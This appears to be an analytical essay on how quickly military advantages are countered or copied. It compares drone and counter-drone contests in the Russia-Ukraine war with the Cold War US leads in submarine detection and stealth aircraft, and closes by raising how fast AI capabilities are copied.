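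Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones in large numbers. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region, which they supplied along a single road. Russia used the drones to watch that road and attack the trucks on it. An analysis published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, including American Abrams tanks, and argued that the drones helped make Ukraine's position unsustainable. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Much of the evidence comes from videos that Russian bloggers chose to publish, so it may exaggerate the drones' share of the damage.

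Ukraine had its own fibre-optic drones in useful numbers by mid-2025, and within months its government had approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs. The copying lag was therefore about 15 months from the first sighting. A lag of one week would count only a prototype, and the army needed thousands of drones. Russia began large-scale use about five months after the first sighting. Nobody found a reliable countermeasure, so the copying lag determined the length of the window, which the formula puts at about 15 − 5 = 10 months. Russia used the drones in Kursk for seven of those months.

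Ukraine's copy of the fibre-optic drone let it attack Russian supply trucks but did not protect Ukrainian ones. A rival's copy of a bomber or a nuclear weapon can deter the leader from using the original, but neither army was going to stop using fibre-optic drones because the other had them. In such cases a copy makes the contest more equal without making the weapon less effective.

The existing countermeasures are mostly physical. Soldiers use shotguns, because a rifle has little chance of hitting a small object moving at 60 km/h from 300 metres away. They also use barriers, and developers are working on radar and acoustic sensors that would give earlier warning. The cable is also a weakness, because the heavy spool leaves less room for explosives and the fibre catches on trees. Over the wooded parts of Kursk, the drones had to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers shot many down. But the drones'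 range has kept growing. In January 2026 it was typically 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50.

### Interceptor drones against the Shahed

The third contest is over Ukraine's cities, which Russia has attacked with Shahed drones since 2022. Russia calls its own versions Geran. A basic Shahed flies at less than 200 km/h, so a missile can hit it easily, but a Patriot missile costs about $3 million and a Shahed about $35,000. Ukraine needed a defence cheap enough to use against hundreds of targets a day.

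Ukraine countered Russian drones with drones of its own. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing Russian drone for the first time, and purpose-built interceptors followed that spring. Moskalenko (2026) explains in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* that a radar team spots the Shahed and a crew launches an interceptor towards it. The pilot has to find the target through the interceptor's camera, close in from behind, and either ram it or detonate the interceptor beside it. The interceptor needs to be only about 30 km/h faster than the Shahed and costs roughly $2,000. Its main weakness is weather, since fog or low cloud can hide the target from the camera.

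Interceptors took about two more years to become a mass weapon. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March 2026. In May Russia launched more long-range drones than in any other month of the war, and Ukraine stopped about 94 percent of them, using machine-gun teams, missiles, aircraft and jamming as well as interceptors.

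Russia also copied the interceptor. By then it needed one, because Ukraine was launching long-range drones, 110 in January 2024 and 7,000 in March 2026. In November 2025 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2025) described Ukrainian soldiers examining a captured Russian interceptor. "They copied our model," said an officer, who added that Russia printed its version from a single block of material, which made it faster and cheaper to produce. The report came about 19 months after Ukraine first used interceptors, but the copying lag may be shorter, since Russia could have been using its copy before Ukraine captured one.

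### The jet-powered drones of 2026

Russia responded to the interceptors with faster, jet-powered drones, which it first launched in the summer of 2025, according to the Kyiv Post. Ukraine recovered one intact on 16 September and first destroyed one with an interceptor at the end of November, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s interceptor drone downs Russia’s jet-propelled Shahed UAV in historic first* reports. At that stage the best interceptors could reach 340 km/h, which Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones* judged fast enough against jets at cruising speed, though Ukraine's defence minister was already calling the jets the key challenge.

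Then Russia introduced faster models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, and built them in large numbers. According to Ukrainian military data that Reuters obtained and Outlook India published, Russia launched about 450 drones flying at 240 to 500 km/h in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August. Moskalenko, who works for a Ukrainian charity that equips the army, gives a top speed of more than 800 km/h. *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that the machine-gun teams defending cities had about a minute to react to older Shaheds, but can have as little as six seconds against the faster drones.

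Interceptors could not rely on chasing the new drones from behind. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h gains nearly 2 kilometres a minute on a Shahed flying at 185 km/h, but it cannot catch a jet drone flying at 450 km/h. Pilots could still catch some jet drones that slowed to save fuel or turned. Russia has been fitting the drones with sensors that detect an approaching object and make the drone accelerate, which removes some of those chances.

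Ukraine's first attempt at a faster interceptor went badly. In early July its military gathered manufacturers to test new models, and several became hard to control above 400 km/h and crashed. The higher speeds also generated more heat, so one company had to redesign its interceptor's frame with more heat-resistant materials, and another model needed a cooling system for its batteries. By September more than 60 companies were working on the problem, but only a handful had shown results.

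The share of jet-powered drones that Ukraine stopped fell to about 57 percent in June, against around 90 percent for propeller-driven drones, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it has intercepted a Russian jet-powered drone with a laser*. It then recovered to 66 percent in October, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). For the week of 22 to 28 November, UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* gives 871 of 1,126, or 77.4 percent. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, an article of 3 December in Under Fire News, describes a rise from 50–60 percent to nearly 80 percent. The official figures support this but do not independently confirm it, since Muchitsch's latest number is the same 77.4 percent, which covers a single week.

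Even so, more drones were getting through. At an interception rate of 57 percent, fewer than 200 jets escaped interception in all of June, while 255 did in the last full week of November. Russia had multiplied the number of jets, which outweighed the improvement in Ukraine's defence.

The totals for all long-range drones and decoys show the same pattern. They come from OBOZ.UA's *Росія намагається протиснути Київ каталізацією терору* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian news site. The percentages are calculated from its counts, so those for September and October differ by one percentage point from its published figures. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

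| Month, 2026 | Launched | Intercepted | Not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 8,150 | 7,642 (94%) | 508 |
| June | 5,749 | 5,289 (92%) | 460 |
| July | 4,515 | 4,073 (90%) | 442 |
| August | 5,004 | 4,307 (86%) | 697 |
| September | 6,438 | 5,575 (87%) | 863 |
| October | 6,076 | 5,294 (87%) | 782 |
| November | 5,990 | 5,182 (87%) | 808 |

Russia launched about a quarter fewer drones in November than in May, but about 60 percent more of them escaped interception. The interception rate fell by only seven percentage points, but this more than doubled the share of drones that got through, from 6 to 13 percent.

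Several things seem to have contributed to the partial recovery. Ukrainian fighter jets, including F-16s and MiG-29s, play a significant role (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*). But they have been running short of air-to-air missiles, and pilots who use cannon risk flying into the debris. New interceptors began to arrive in the autumn. In October, for example, a jet-powered Ukrainian interceptor destroyed a Geran-5 at 430 km/h (Safronov, 2026, *1020th Brigade’s Jet Drone Shoots Down Geran-5 at 430 km/h*). Nobody has published figures that separate the contributions of aircraft, interceptors and jamming.

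On 2 December Russia sent dozens of Geran-5 drones and small cruise missiles against Kyiv in daylight and killed nearly a dozen people. *Rusia ataca ciudades ucranianas debido a fallos en el frente* (2026), an article by The Economist's Kyiv correspondent published in Infobae, reports that the defences are increasingly effective but that large numbers can overwhelm them.

Ukraine's countermeasures took about five months to reach 77 percent, counting from June 2026, when Russia began using jets in large numbers. Counting from the summer of 2025, when the first jets appeared, they took well over a year. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. This is partly fair, since the leaders had an intact sample nine months before the surge. But the sample was a slower model, and the July test failed because of engineering problems that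 foresight would not have removed. An earlier start would at least have let the manufacturers discover the heat and control problems sooner.

### Why the counts disagree

Sources give different numbers for the same month, partly because they define a jet-powered drone differently. For June 2026, Harasym and colleagues count about 350, while the Reuters figures include 450 drones flying between 240 and 500 km/h. Other sources count by model, and the Geran-5 is hard to classify because it looks and flies more like a cruise missile. The air force calls it a "missile drone", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Enemy launches 35 rocket-powered UAVs throughout day, mainly targeting Kyiv*, and OBOZ.UA says the daily statistics have listed it sometimes as a missile and sometimes as a drone. Classification also affects the interception rate, because counting the hardest target as a missile raises the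 rate for drones without any improvement in the defence.

Some totals also include the cheap decoy drones, such as the Gerbera and the Parody, that Russia launches to distract the defenders. The Armed Forces of Ukraine count 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October and say they destroyed 75 percent. OBOZ.UA includes decoys but counts only 6,076 drones that month, of which it says Ukraine intercepted 5,294 (87 percent). A count that includes decoys should be the larger of the two, so the sources must also differ in some other way, perhaps in the hours they cover. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's monthly tally, counts 6,421 drones in November from night attacks alone, more than OBOZ.UA's total for the month.

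The figures for interceptors are less reliable. Harasym and colleagues write that interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types in May 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* quotes the then defence minister's figure of more than 33,000 for March, which probably includes small reconnaissance drones over the front line. Nearly all of these statistics also come from the Ukrainian side. The fall and recovery in the jet interception rate are still believable, because the Ukrainian military had no obvious reason to invent the fall, and foreign reporters in Kyiv saw its effects.

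### Where AI guidance has changed the contest

AI has had its clearest effect on jamming. A jammer usually cuts a drone's link just before the target, so engineers have given some FPV drones software that locks on to the target and steers the final approach without the pilot. In the example above, a jammer covering 1,000 channels reached 1 kilometre. A drone flying at 60 km/h crosses that distance in a minute, so the software has to work for only that long.

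Long-range drones have to fly without help for much longer. Ukraine used to divert some Shaheds by feeding them false GPS positions, but many of the jet-powered ones now have 16-channel aerials that resist this. Kyiv has also built a ring of jammers that disrupts approaching drones' communications. According to 24 Канал's *Україна дістає російський тил, а Кремль втрачає контроль*, drones that lose both GPS and their radio link switch to software that searches for a target until the fuel runs out. It relays the view of Rob Lee, an American analyst, that the software recognises targets poorly and makes many false identifications. If this second-hand account is right, jamming a long-range drone no longer removes the danger, because a drone that misses its intended target may hit a block of flats instead.

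Defenders would like to use AI to hit jets that their interceptors are too slow to catch from behind. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h can still meet a 450 km/h jet head-on, but they approach each other at more than 200 metres a second, so a pilot whose camera first shows the jet at 1 kilometre has less than five seconds to hit it. Software that predicts the jet's path could do this more reliably than a pilot. Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said that Ukraine had already made successful head-on interceptions, with guidance software and with human pilots, but that the method needed more work before large-scale use.

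So far, AI guidance has made some jammers less useful and may yet save the slower interceptors from obsolescence. No one has published hit rates comparing drones with and without AI guidance, and the 2026 recovery happened before head-on interception was ready for wide use.

### What made the cycles short

| Move | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Russian armoured attacks in fog, October 2025 | Thermal cameras on many more Ukrainian drones, by December | About 2 months |
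| Russian fibre-optic drones, first documented in March 2024 | Ukrainian prototype | 1 week |
| Same | Ukrainian copies in useful numbers, mid-2025 | About 15 months |
| Same | Reliable countermeasure | None by mid-2026 |
| Shahed drones, 2022 | Interceptor drones, first used in spring 2024 and on a mass scale in spring 2026 | About 18 months to first use, and about 3½ years to mass use |
| Ukrainian interceptors, spring 2024 | Russian copy, by November 2025 | About 19 months at most |
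| Jet-powered drones in large numbers, June 2026 | Interception of jets back to 77 percent, late November | About 5 months, and partial |

The estimate of two weeks to three months applies to adjustments to existing equipment. New kinds of weapon and defence took longer. Ukraine needed about five months to partially counter the jets, about 15 months to copy fibre-optic drones in useful numbers, and about three and a half years to use interceptors against the Shahed on a mass scale. These lags are no shorter than those of the Second World War, when rivals often countered a new radar or beam within a few months.

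The adjustments are quick partly because the parts are cheap and many come from hobby drones, so a failed design wastes a few thousand dollars and some weeks. Ukrainian engineers also talk directly to the soldiers who use their products, which Kirichenko considers the way to stay ahead. BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says its development cycles usually take weeks (Adamowski 2026, *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones*). Major changes to Ukraine's long-range drones take four to six weeks, according to Molloy.

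Constant fighting lets engineers find out within days whether a change works. Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. Israel, by contrast, had to wait until 1982 to prove its method against Syrian missiles. Each side's drones also fall on the other's territory every day, so neither can keep a design secret for long. The US Army has no such war to learn from, and CEPA's author estimates that it works on a cycle of three or four years. In early 2026 it was only just buying its first heavy bomber drones, a type that Ukraine developed in the spring of 2022.

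Russia and Ukraine both bought their fibre-optic spools from China, so neither could cut off the other's supply, as the United States tried to do with the Soviet Union's uranium. Harasym and colleagues report that early in 2026 a Chinese state company sent Russia 46 tonnes of raw material for making carbon fibre. Ukraine, which relied heavily on Chinese drones, has begun to replace them with its own models because it fears losing the supply. If China favoured one side, the other would probably take longer to copy new weapons.

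Production explains most of the longer lags. Both sides knew how to make a fibre-optic drone long before they could get enough fibre. Ukraine's new interceptors were destroying jet-powered drones by September 2026, but manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough interceptors and training pilots could take up to six months (ABC News, *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*, 2026). Production limited Russia too. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, wrote in August that Russia was launching its jet-powered drones straight from the factory (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*). Ukrainian intelligence put output at about 3,000 a month, close to the 2,850 launched in August, so faster design work would not have let Russia launch many more that month.

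Ballistic missiles are the main exception to the quick pace of countermeasures in this war. They fall much faster than any drone, and Ukraine relies on scarce American Patriot interceptors to stop them. It has no cheap substitute, despite having been under attack since 2022. Its engineers are as close to the front as they are for drones and get feedback just as constantly, but a small company cannot use hobby parts to build an interceptor that can hit a ballistic missile. Ukraine has instead attacked the launchers. Infobae reports that the 2 December attack on Kyiv was meant to include ballistic missiles aimed at the city's bridges, but a Ukrainian drone operation disrupted the launches.

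## When did a first mover keep its advantage for decades?

In the contests over radar and drones, the rival usually had some kind of answer within months. Two American advantages lasted much longer. From about 1960 the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines from far away while its own submarines were hard to hear, and Soviet submarines did not come close to matching American ones until the mid-1980s. In 1983 the US Air Force put the first stealth aircraft into service, and no rival had a stealth fighter in service until 2017.

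### Hearing submarines across an ocean

Radar does not work through seawater, so in the Second World War navies mostly found submarines when they surfaced, or searched for them at short range with sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. A nuclear-powered submarine can stay submerged for its whole patrol. In exercises in 1955 the first one, USS Nautilus, made simulated attacks on 16 ships while running at 24 knots, and it could outrun the homing torpedoes of the time.

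The nuclear submarine's weakness was noise, because the pumps that cooled its reactor and the gears between its turbines and propellers ran all the time. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003), a history of the US Navy's contest with Soviet submarines, describes how the navy came to rely on listening for such sounds. In 1951, before Nautilus had sailed, engineers laid a test line of underwater microphones in the Bahamas. By 1958 the navy had lines along both American coasts and off Hawaii, in a secret network called SOSUS.

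Engineers laid the microphones at the depth where sound travels most slowly. Sound waves bend back towards that layer from above and below, so they stay in it and travel for thousands of kilometres. Each line of microphones was about 300 metres long, which let operators listen in one direction at a time. The listening beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the length of the line. A 50-hertz hum has a wavelength of 30 metres in water, so the beam is about 0.1 radians (6 degrees) wide.

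Equipment on shore then split the sound into narrow bands of frequency. A pump hums at one steady frequency, while the sea makes noise at all of them. Listening to a band 0.1 hertz wide instead of 100 hertz removes about 99.9 percent of the noise and leaves the hum untouched. (These frequencies are illustrative.)

In 1961 underwater listening arrays on the American east coast followed one of the US Navy's own missile submarines all the way to the United Kingdom. In July 1962 an array off Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine near Iceland, more than 6,000 kilometres away. The navy was slow to believe how well the system worked. According to *Faulty Intelligence Nearly "Sank" SOSUS During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article from the network's veterans' association, IUSSCAA, the analysts who checked the Barbados recording mistook the submarine for an American oiler. A chance discovery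 later revealed the mistake.

A detection gave only a rough area to search, so the navy sent patrol aircraft or submarines to find the boat. It concentrated on narrow passages that Soviet submarines had to use to reach the open ocean, especially the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. By 1974 it had 22 listening stations.

The navy also made its own submarines quieter. In the Thresher class of the early 1960s, the engines and gears sat on a flexible raft inside the hull, so less of their vibration reached the water. The raft made the boat larger, more expensive and a few knots slower. But a quiet submarine can also detect enemy submarines more easily, because its own noise does not drown out theirs. In its annual report for the year to June 1961, the Atlantic Fleet said that Tullibee, another new design, could detect other submarines more than 100 miles away.

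### Why Soviet submarines stayed noisy

The Soviet Union deployed 55 first-generation nuclear submarines between 1958 and 1968. Their two reactors, two fast-turning propellers and double hull made them loud. The next generation, which began to appear in 1968, was still easy to hear, and Cote writes that by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s.

Engineers everywhere understood the principle of quieting submarines. Robert Morse, the assistant navy secretary for research, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in the American technology and that the Soviet Union could take the same steps. The Americans had examined each piece of machinery, how it was mounted and how its pipes carried sound into the sea, because their own listening arrays had shown them how much noise mattered. The arrays often picked up worn machinery on American submarines, and they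 detected Thresher's propeller during its early trials. Soviet designers had much less of this feedback because their navy paid less attention to hunting submarines.

Quieting also required good manufacturing. USS Gurnard, a later American submarine, was surprisingly noisy, and engineers traced the noise to many small imperfections in suppliers' parts rather than to a particular design flaw. The navy had to impose costly quality control on all its suppliers. The Soviet Navy had more trouble imposing such control because its shipyards belonged to separate and powerful ministries. It also may not have tried very hard for a long time. The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* quotes Ira Dyer, an acoustics expert at MIT, as saying that for years the Soviets "didn't seem to give a damn" about noise.

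American planners kept expecting Soviet submarines to improve faster than they did. In 1946 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 300 advanced diesel submarines by 1950, but it commissioned only 21 fully comparable ones between 1949 and 1958. Navy specialists later assured the government that the Delta class would be quiet when it went to sea in 1976, and lost credibility when it was not. But these mistakes probably lengthened the American lead, because the navy prepared for a better opponent than it faced. Navy Secretary Paul Nitze said in 1965 that training against American submarines had much the same effect.

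### What the Walker ring told Moscow

The Soviet Navy learned how exposed its submarines were from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who began selling secrets in late 1967. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, his spy ring let the Soviet Union decipher secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984. Walker retired from the navy in 1976, but he had recruited his son, his brother and his best friend. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after his former wife reported him.

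Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, concluded that the Walker spy ring had given Moscow access to data on weapons and sensors and to naval tactics, according to USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring* (2014). The history blog Station HYPO says the ring also revealed the locations of the underwater listening devices.

In 1975 the Soviet Navy practised cutting Western sea lanes in worldwide exercises. In later exercises it concentrated on protecting its own missile submarines close to home. American intelligence analysts could not explain the change until the US Navy uncovered the spy ring and learned which American secrets Soviet commanders had been reading.

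Most of the American advantage came after the ring gave the Soviet Union a good source on it, which suggests that Soviet ignorance explains only part of the advantage. Moscow could have begun to learn of its problem in 1967, about seven years after the advantage began. Its first fairly quiet nuclear submarine, the Victor III, followed in 1978, and the Akula, which roughly matched many American boats, in the mid-1980s. Soviet admirals may have drawn the right conclusion from the intercepted messages later than 1967, and nobody outside Russia knows when they did. But even if they did so only in the mid-1970s, when their behaviour changed, they needed about ten more years to approach parity.

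### Quieter submarines and the Toshiba sale

The Victor III surprised the US Navy, whose chief, Admiral James Watkins, told the Senate in 1984 that his staff had misjudged how much noise it made. American ships could still find it with a towed array, a long line of microphones pulled behind a ship or submarine, which picked up the low-pitched sound of its propeller. Cote infers from this that Soviet engineers had quieted the machinery, probably with rafts like Thresher's, and that the propeller was the main thing left to fix.

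A propeller makes less noise if its blades have a complicated curved shape, and the Soviet Union lacked machine tools precise enough to cut it. Western allies and Japan had agreed not to sell such tools to communist countries. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links bought them anyway. In April 1981 it acquired four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could move along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers and software that controlled them. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was selling a simpler model for a civilian electricity project. Four smaller machines, disguised as drilling machines, followed in 1983.

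The tools went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where engineers had installed two of the large machines by December 1983 and had all four smaller ones working by late 1984. The sale cannot explain the Victor III, which went to sea three years before the first order. It could explain part of the Akula's quietness, since the Akula did not have the propeller sound that gave away the Victor III, but the timing is tight because the first Akulas appeared at about the same time as the machines. Toshiba also claimed that the Soviet Union already had comparable French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* (1987). The head of the French manufacturer said that any such sale must have involved equipment delivered in the 1970s. Toshiba had an interest in making this claim, but if it was true, the Soviet Union had some of the necessary tools for years before it built a quiet submarine.

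Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) reported an American figure of about $30 billion for a new generation of submarine-hunting equipment. The eight machines cost the Soviet Union about $28 million, so even the lowest estimate of the damage was more than 35 times the price. But that comparison is fair only if the machines caused the whole loss, and Soviet shipyards had also needed years of work on everything else inside the hull.

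Quieting did particular harm to SOSUS because its arrays got their great range from the deep layer, where sound spreads mostly sideways and its strength falls roughly in proportion to distance. There, a submarine that makes a hundredth of the noise can be heard only about a hundredth as far away, so an array that once heard it at 6,000 kilometres would hear it at 60. In the open sea, sound spreads in every direction and its strength falls with the square of the distance, so the same reduction in noise cuts the detection range to a tenth.

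By the mid-1980s the Akula could slip past SOSUS. Kinnard McKee, the admiral in charge of nuclear propulsion, predicted in 1986 that eventually "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything". American ships, aircraft and submarines could still track an Akula by working together, but one participant said it took the entire navy to find and follow one boat. The Cold War ended before the Soviet Union had replaced most of its louder submarines.

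### What the lead at sea was worth

For more than a decade the United States could follow Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass American listening stations to get within range of American cities. American submarines often picked them up there and trailed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. They also trailed other types, such as a Soviet cruise-missile submarine that USS Guardfish followed for 25 days in the Pacific in 1972.

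But a navy that can hear a submarine may still be unable to sink it. A torpedo needs to be about one and a half times as fast as its target to be sure of catching it. Until the Mk 48 arrived in 1972, the US Navy had no conventional torpedo fast enough for a nuclear submarine travelling at 25 to 30 knots, so it relied on nuclear-armed weapons and on sneaking into a good firing position.

Firing also gave up much of the advantage of being quiet. In Cote's example, a 60-knot torpedo fired from ten nautical miles away takes ten minutes to arrive, and the target hears it almost from the start. For the first eight minutes the attacker has to move slowly and stay pointed at the target, because it steers the torpedo through a wire. The target can use that time to fire back along the same line.

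The Soviet Union found a way round the listening stations in 1973, when it deployed the first Delta submarines. Their missiles had a range of 3,500 to almost 5,000 miles, so the submarines could strike the United States from Arctic waters near home, where the rest of the Soviet Navy could protect them. This countermeasure came about twelve years before the Akula and did not require quieter submarines, as the Deltas were still noisy.

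The US Navy responded by planning to send its submarines into those waters at the start of a war. In almost all unclassified studies of the plan, analysts doubted it would work, because sound doesn't travel as far in shallow seas. The Soviet Navy still acted as if it might, keeping many of its best attack submarines at home to guard the missile boats instead of sending them against Atlantic shipping. American commanders encouraged this fear. At least three times in the 1980s, they sent every available attack submarine to sea within days, partly to show Moscow how fast they could reach those waters.

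These were real benefits, but they did not give the United States control over Soviet policy. The Soviet Union had put most of its effort into land-based nuclear missiles, so it could have retaliated even if it had lost every submarine.

The lead was also hard to use politically without giving it away. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe this as a general dilemma, because a secret capability deters nobody but revealing it lets a rival start work on a countermeasure. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it with a similar one and when the rival might not be able to counter it. For years the US Navy hid what SOSUS could do. Its crews tracked Soviet submarines only by listening and often practised on fishing trawlers. The Navy publicly described its plan to hunt Soviet missile submarines in 1986, when its lead was shrinking and it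 had less to lose.

### Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft has surfaces shaped to reflect radar waves away from the radar that sent them, and coatings that absorb some of the rest. Engineers measure an aircraft's echo by its radar cross-section, σ, the area of a simple reflector that would return the same echo. Because the echo fades with the fourth power of distance, the range R at which a given radar can detect an aircraft depends on the fourth root of σ:

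R₂ = R₁ × (σ₂ / σ₁)^(1/4)

Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary fighter, with a σ of 5 square metres, at 200 kilometres. The same radar would detect an aircraft with the σ of a golf ball, about 0.0015 square metres, at about 26 kilometres. The echo is more than 3,000 times weaker, but the range falls only by a factor of about eight. With radars 100 kilometres apart, an ordinary fighter could not pass between them undetected, but the stealthy one would still have a gap of nearly 50 kilometres.

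The F-117 was the first aircraft built on this principle to enter service. It flew only at night from a remote base in Nevada, and the American government did not acknowledge it until November 1988. In the 1991 Gulf War, about 40 F-117s flew some 1,300 missions against Iraq, including attacks on the centre of Baghdad, and none was lost. Other aircraft were jamming and bombing Iraqi radars at the same time, so stealth only partly explains the lack of losses.

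Long-wave radar partly counters stealth aircraft. Shaping works best when an aircraft's surfaces are much larger than the radar's wavelength, and the radars that guide missiles use wavelengths of a few centimetres. At a wavelength of about two metres, a tail fin or wing tip is roughly as large as the wave and scatters it widely, whatever the part's shape. Long-wave radar can therefore give warning of an aircraft, but it cannot locate one precisely. With a ten-metre aerial, the beam is about 0.2 radians wide, or 10 kilometres across at a distance of 50 kilometres. Operators can narrow this down by comparing echoes, but usually not enough to guide a missile, so they still need a short-wave radar to hit the aircraft.

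On 27 March 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with a missile of 1960s design. By the usual account, which rests largely on the recollections of the battery's commander, the crew found the aircraft with an old long-wave search radar and switched on its guidance radar only briefly, at close range. NATO had also been flying similar routes night after night, a mistake the United States had already made with its B-52s over Hanoi. Serbia shot down no other stealth aircraft, and the F-117 stayed in service until 2008.

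Copies took longer. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, 29 years after the United States announced the F-117, and Russia received its first production Su-57 at the end of 2020. Part of that delay had causes other than the difficulty of stealth. The Soviet Union, the rival best placed to copy the F-117, collapsed three years after the announcement. Russia then had little money for new fighters, and China began work on the J-20 only in the late 1990s.

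Stealth made it cheaper and safer for the United States to attack weaker countries such as Iraq and Serbia. Its effect on relations with nuclear-armed rivals is harder to show. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, counts the public unveiling of the F-117 and the B-2 stealth bomber among the moves that worked against the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. Such moves are meant to make a rival waste resources on countering a weapon that it only partly understands. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the same two aircraft as case studies of this tactic. Stealth threatened the Soviet Union's enormous investment in air defence, but the Soviet economy was already failing in 1988, so any extra spending on radars probably made little difference to how the Cold War ended.

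The United States also built only 59 production F-117s and 21 B-2s, enough to open the way for other bombers but far too few to win a war against a major power on their own.

### What kept the rivals behind

Four conditions could explain why an advantage lasts. The table compares them with what happened in each case.

| Condition | Submarine detection | Stealth aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The rival does not know that it is behind | Yes, until 1967 or somewhat later | Yes, until 1988 |
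| The rival cannot observe how the weapon works | Only partly; the principle was familiar | No; the underlying theory was public |
| Copying needs an industry that the rival lacks | Yes, until the 1980s | Yes, for decades |
| The leader keeps improving | Yes, until the gains began to run out | Yes |

Ignorance explains only the early years in both cases, but it can sustain an advantage for much longer on its own. The Walker ring helped the Soviet Union read American naval messages for about 17 years, and the Americans did not respond because they did not know. Once they found out, they could change their codes and procedures without building a new industry, so an advantage that depends entirely on secrecy can end within weeks even if it has lasted for decades.

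Keeping the underlying science secret mattered least to keeping a lead. The mathematics that Lockheed used to design the F-117 came partly from Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who published his work on how edges scatter radio waves in the Soviet Union in 1962. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971. The Soviet Union had the theory first, but lacked the American computers, materials and flight-control software that turned it into an aircraft.

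The lack of a suitable industry is the condition that fits both cases best. It mattered especially at sea. Countering a weapon usually takes less work than copying it, but Soviet submarines could escape the arrays only by becoming as quiet as American ones, which required the same rafts, propellers and quality control. The exception was the Delta's longer-range missile, which used a skill the Soviet Union already had.

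Continued improvement also helped first movers keep their lead, but with submarines it reached a limit. Each class of American attack submarine after Thresher was quieter than the one before, but once both sides' submarines are quieter than the surrounding sea, further quieting gives little advantage. Stealth aircraft were further from such a limit, and by the time China fielded the J-20, the United States had gone from the F-117 to the F-22 and the F-35.

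Both advantages also lasted while rivals had little chance to examine the weapons or learn from encounters with them. When jamming sends a bomber astray or a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the rival can see that something has changed. Soviet submarine crews, by contrast, often came home unaware that an American submarine had trailed them for a month. Nobody outside the United States could examine an F-117 until one crashed in Serbia, 16 years after the type entered service.

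### Do these cases tell us what to expect?

These two cases are a poor guide to how often advantages last, because we picked them for having lasted. A condition that holds in both could also hold in many contests that ended quickly. For example, the Soviet Union lacked the industry for a bomb in 1945, but Stalin's crash programme closed that gap in four years, ending the American nuclear monopoly. Soviet submarine designers never had anything like that priority. An industrial gap may therefore last only while the rival gives priority to other things.

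Window, the radar-reflecting foil, is a clearer contrast because copying it required no special industry and the Germans adapted to it in just over three weeks.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, since the best-kept advantages may still be secret. Cote notes that American signals intelligence against Soviet submarines was probably important throughout the Cold War and was still classified in 2003. Historians could not have counted the Walker spy ring as a long-lived advantage until it was exposed in 1985.

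The United States never tested either lead in war against an equal opponent. Iraq and Serbia were far weaker, and American and Soviet submarines never fought. There were warnings that the advantage at sea was less complete than it seemed. In October 1962, for example, five Soviet submarines sailed for the Caribbean during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Americans did not detect them until they reached the ships blockading Cuba.

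A war would probably have shortened the American lead at sea. Soviet commanders would have noticed within weeks that their submarines were not coming back. They could not have built quieter ones in time, but in the first days of the war their navy could instead have tried to cut the cables from the American listening arrays or bomb the stations where the cables came ashore. There were a few dozen of these stations at most, and Walker's ring had given Moscow the locations of the arrays. In 1973, Israeli troops similarly overran missile batteries that their air force had not learned to jam.

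## How quickly are AI capabilities themselves copied?

The Soviet Union could not build a quiet submarine until it had better machine tools, and China could not match the F-22 without better engines. If AI does much of the work of designing weapons, a rival will also need good AI to copy or counter them. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the military case for racing to build advanced AI. That case holds only while the rival's AI stays behind, so it matters how long a follower takes to match the leader's models.

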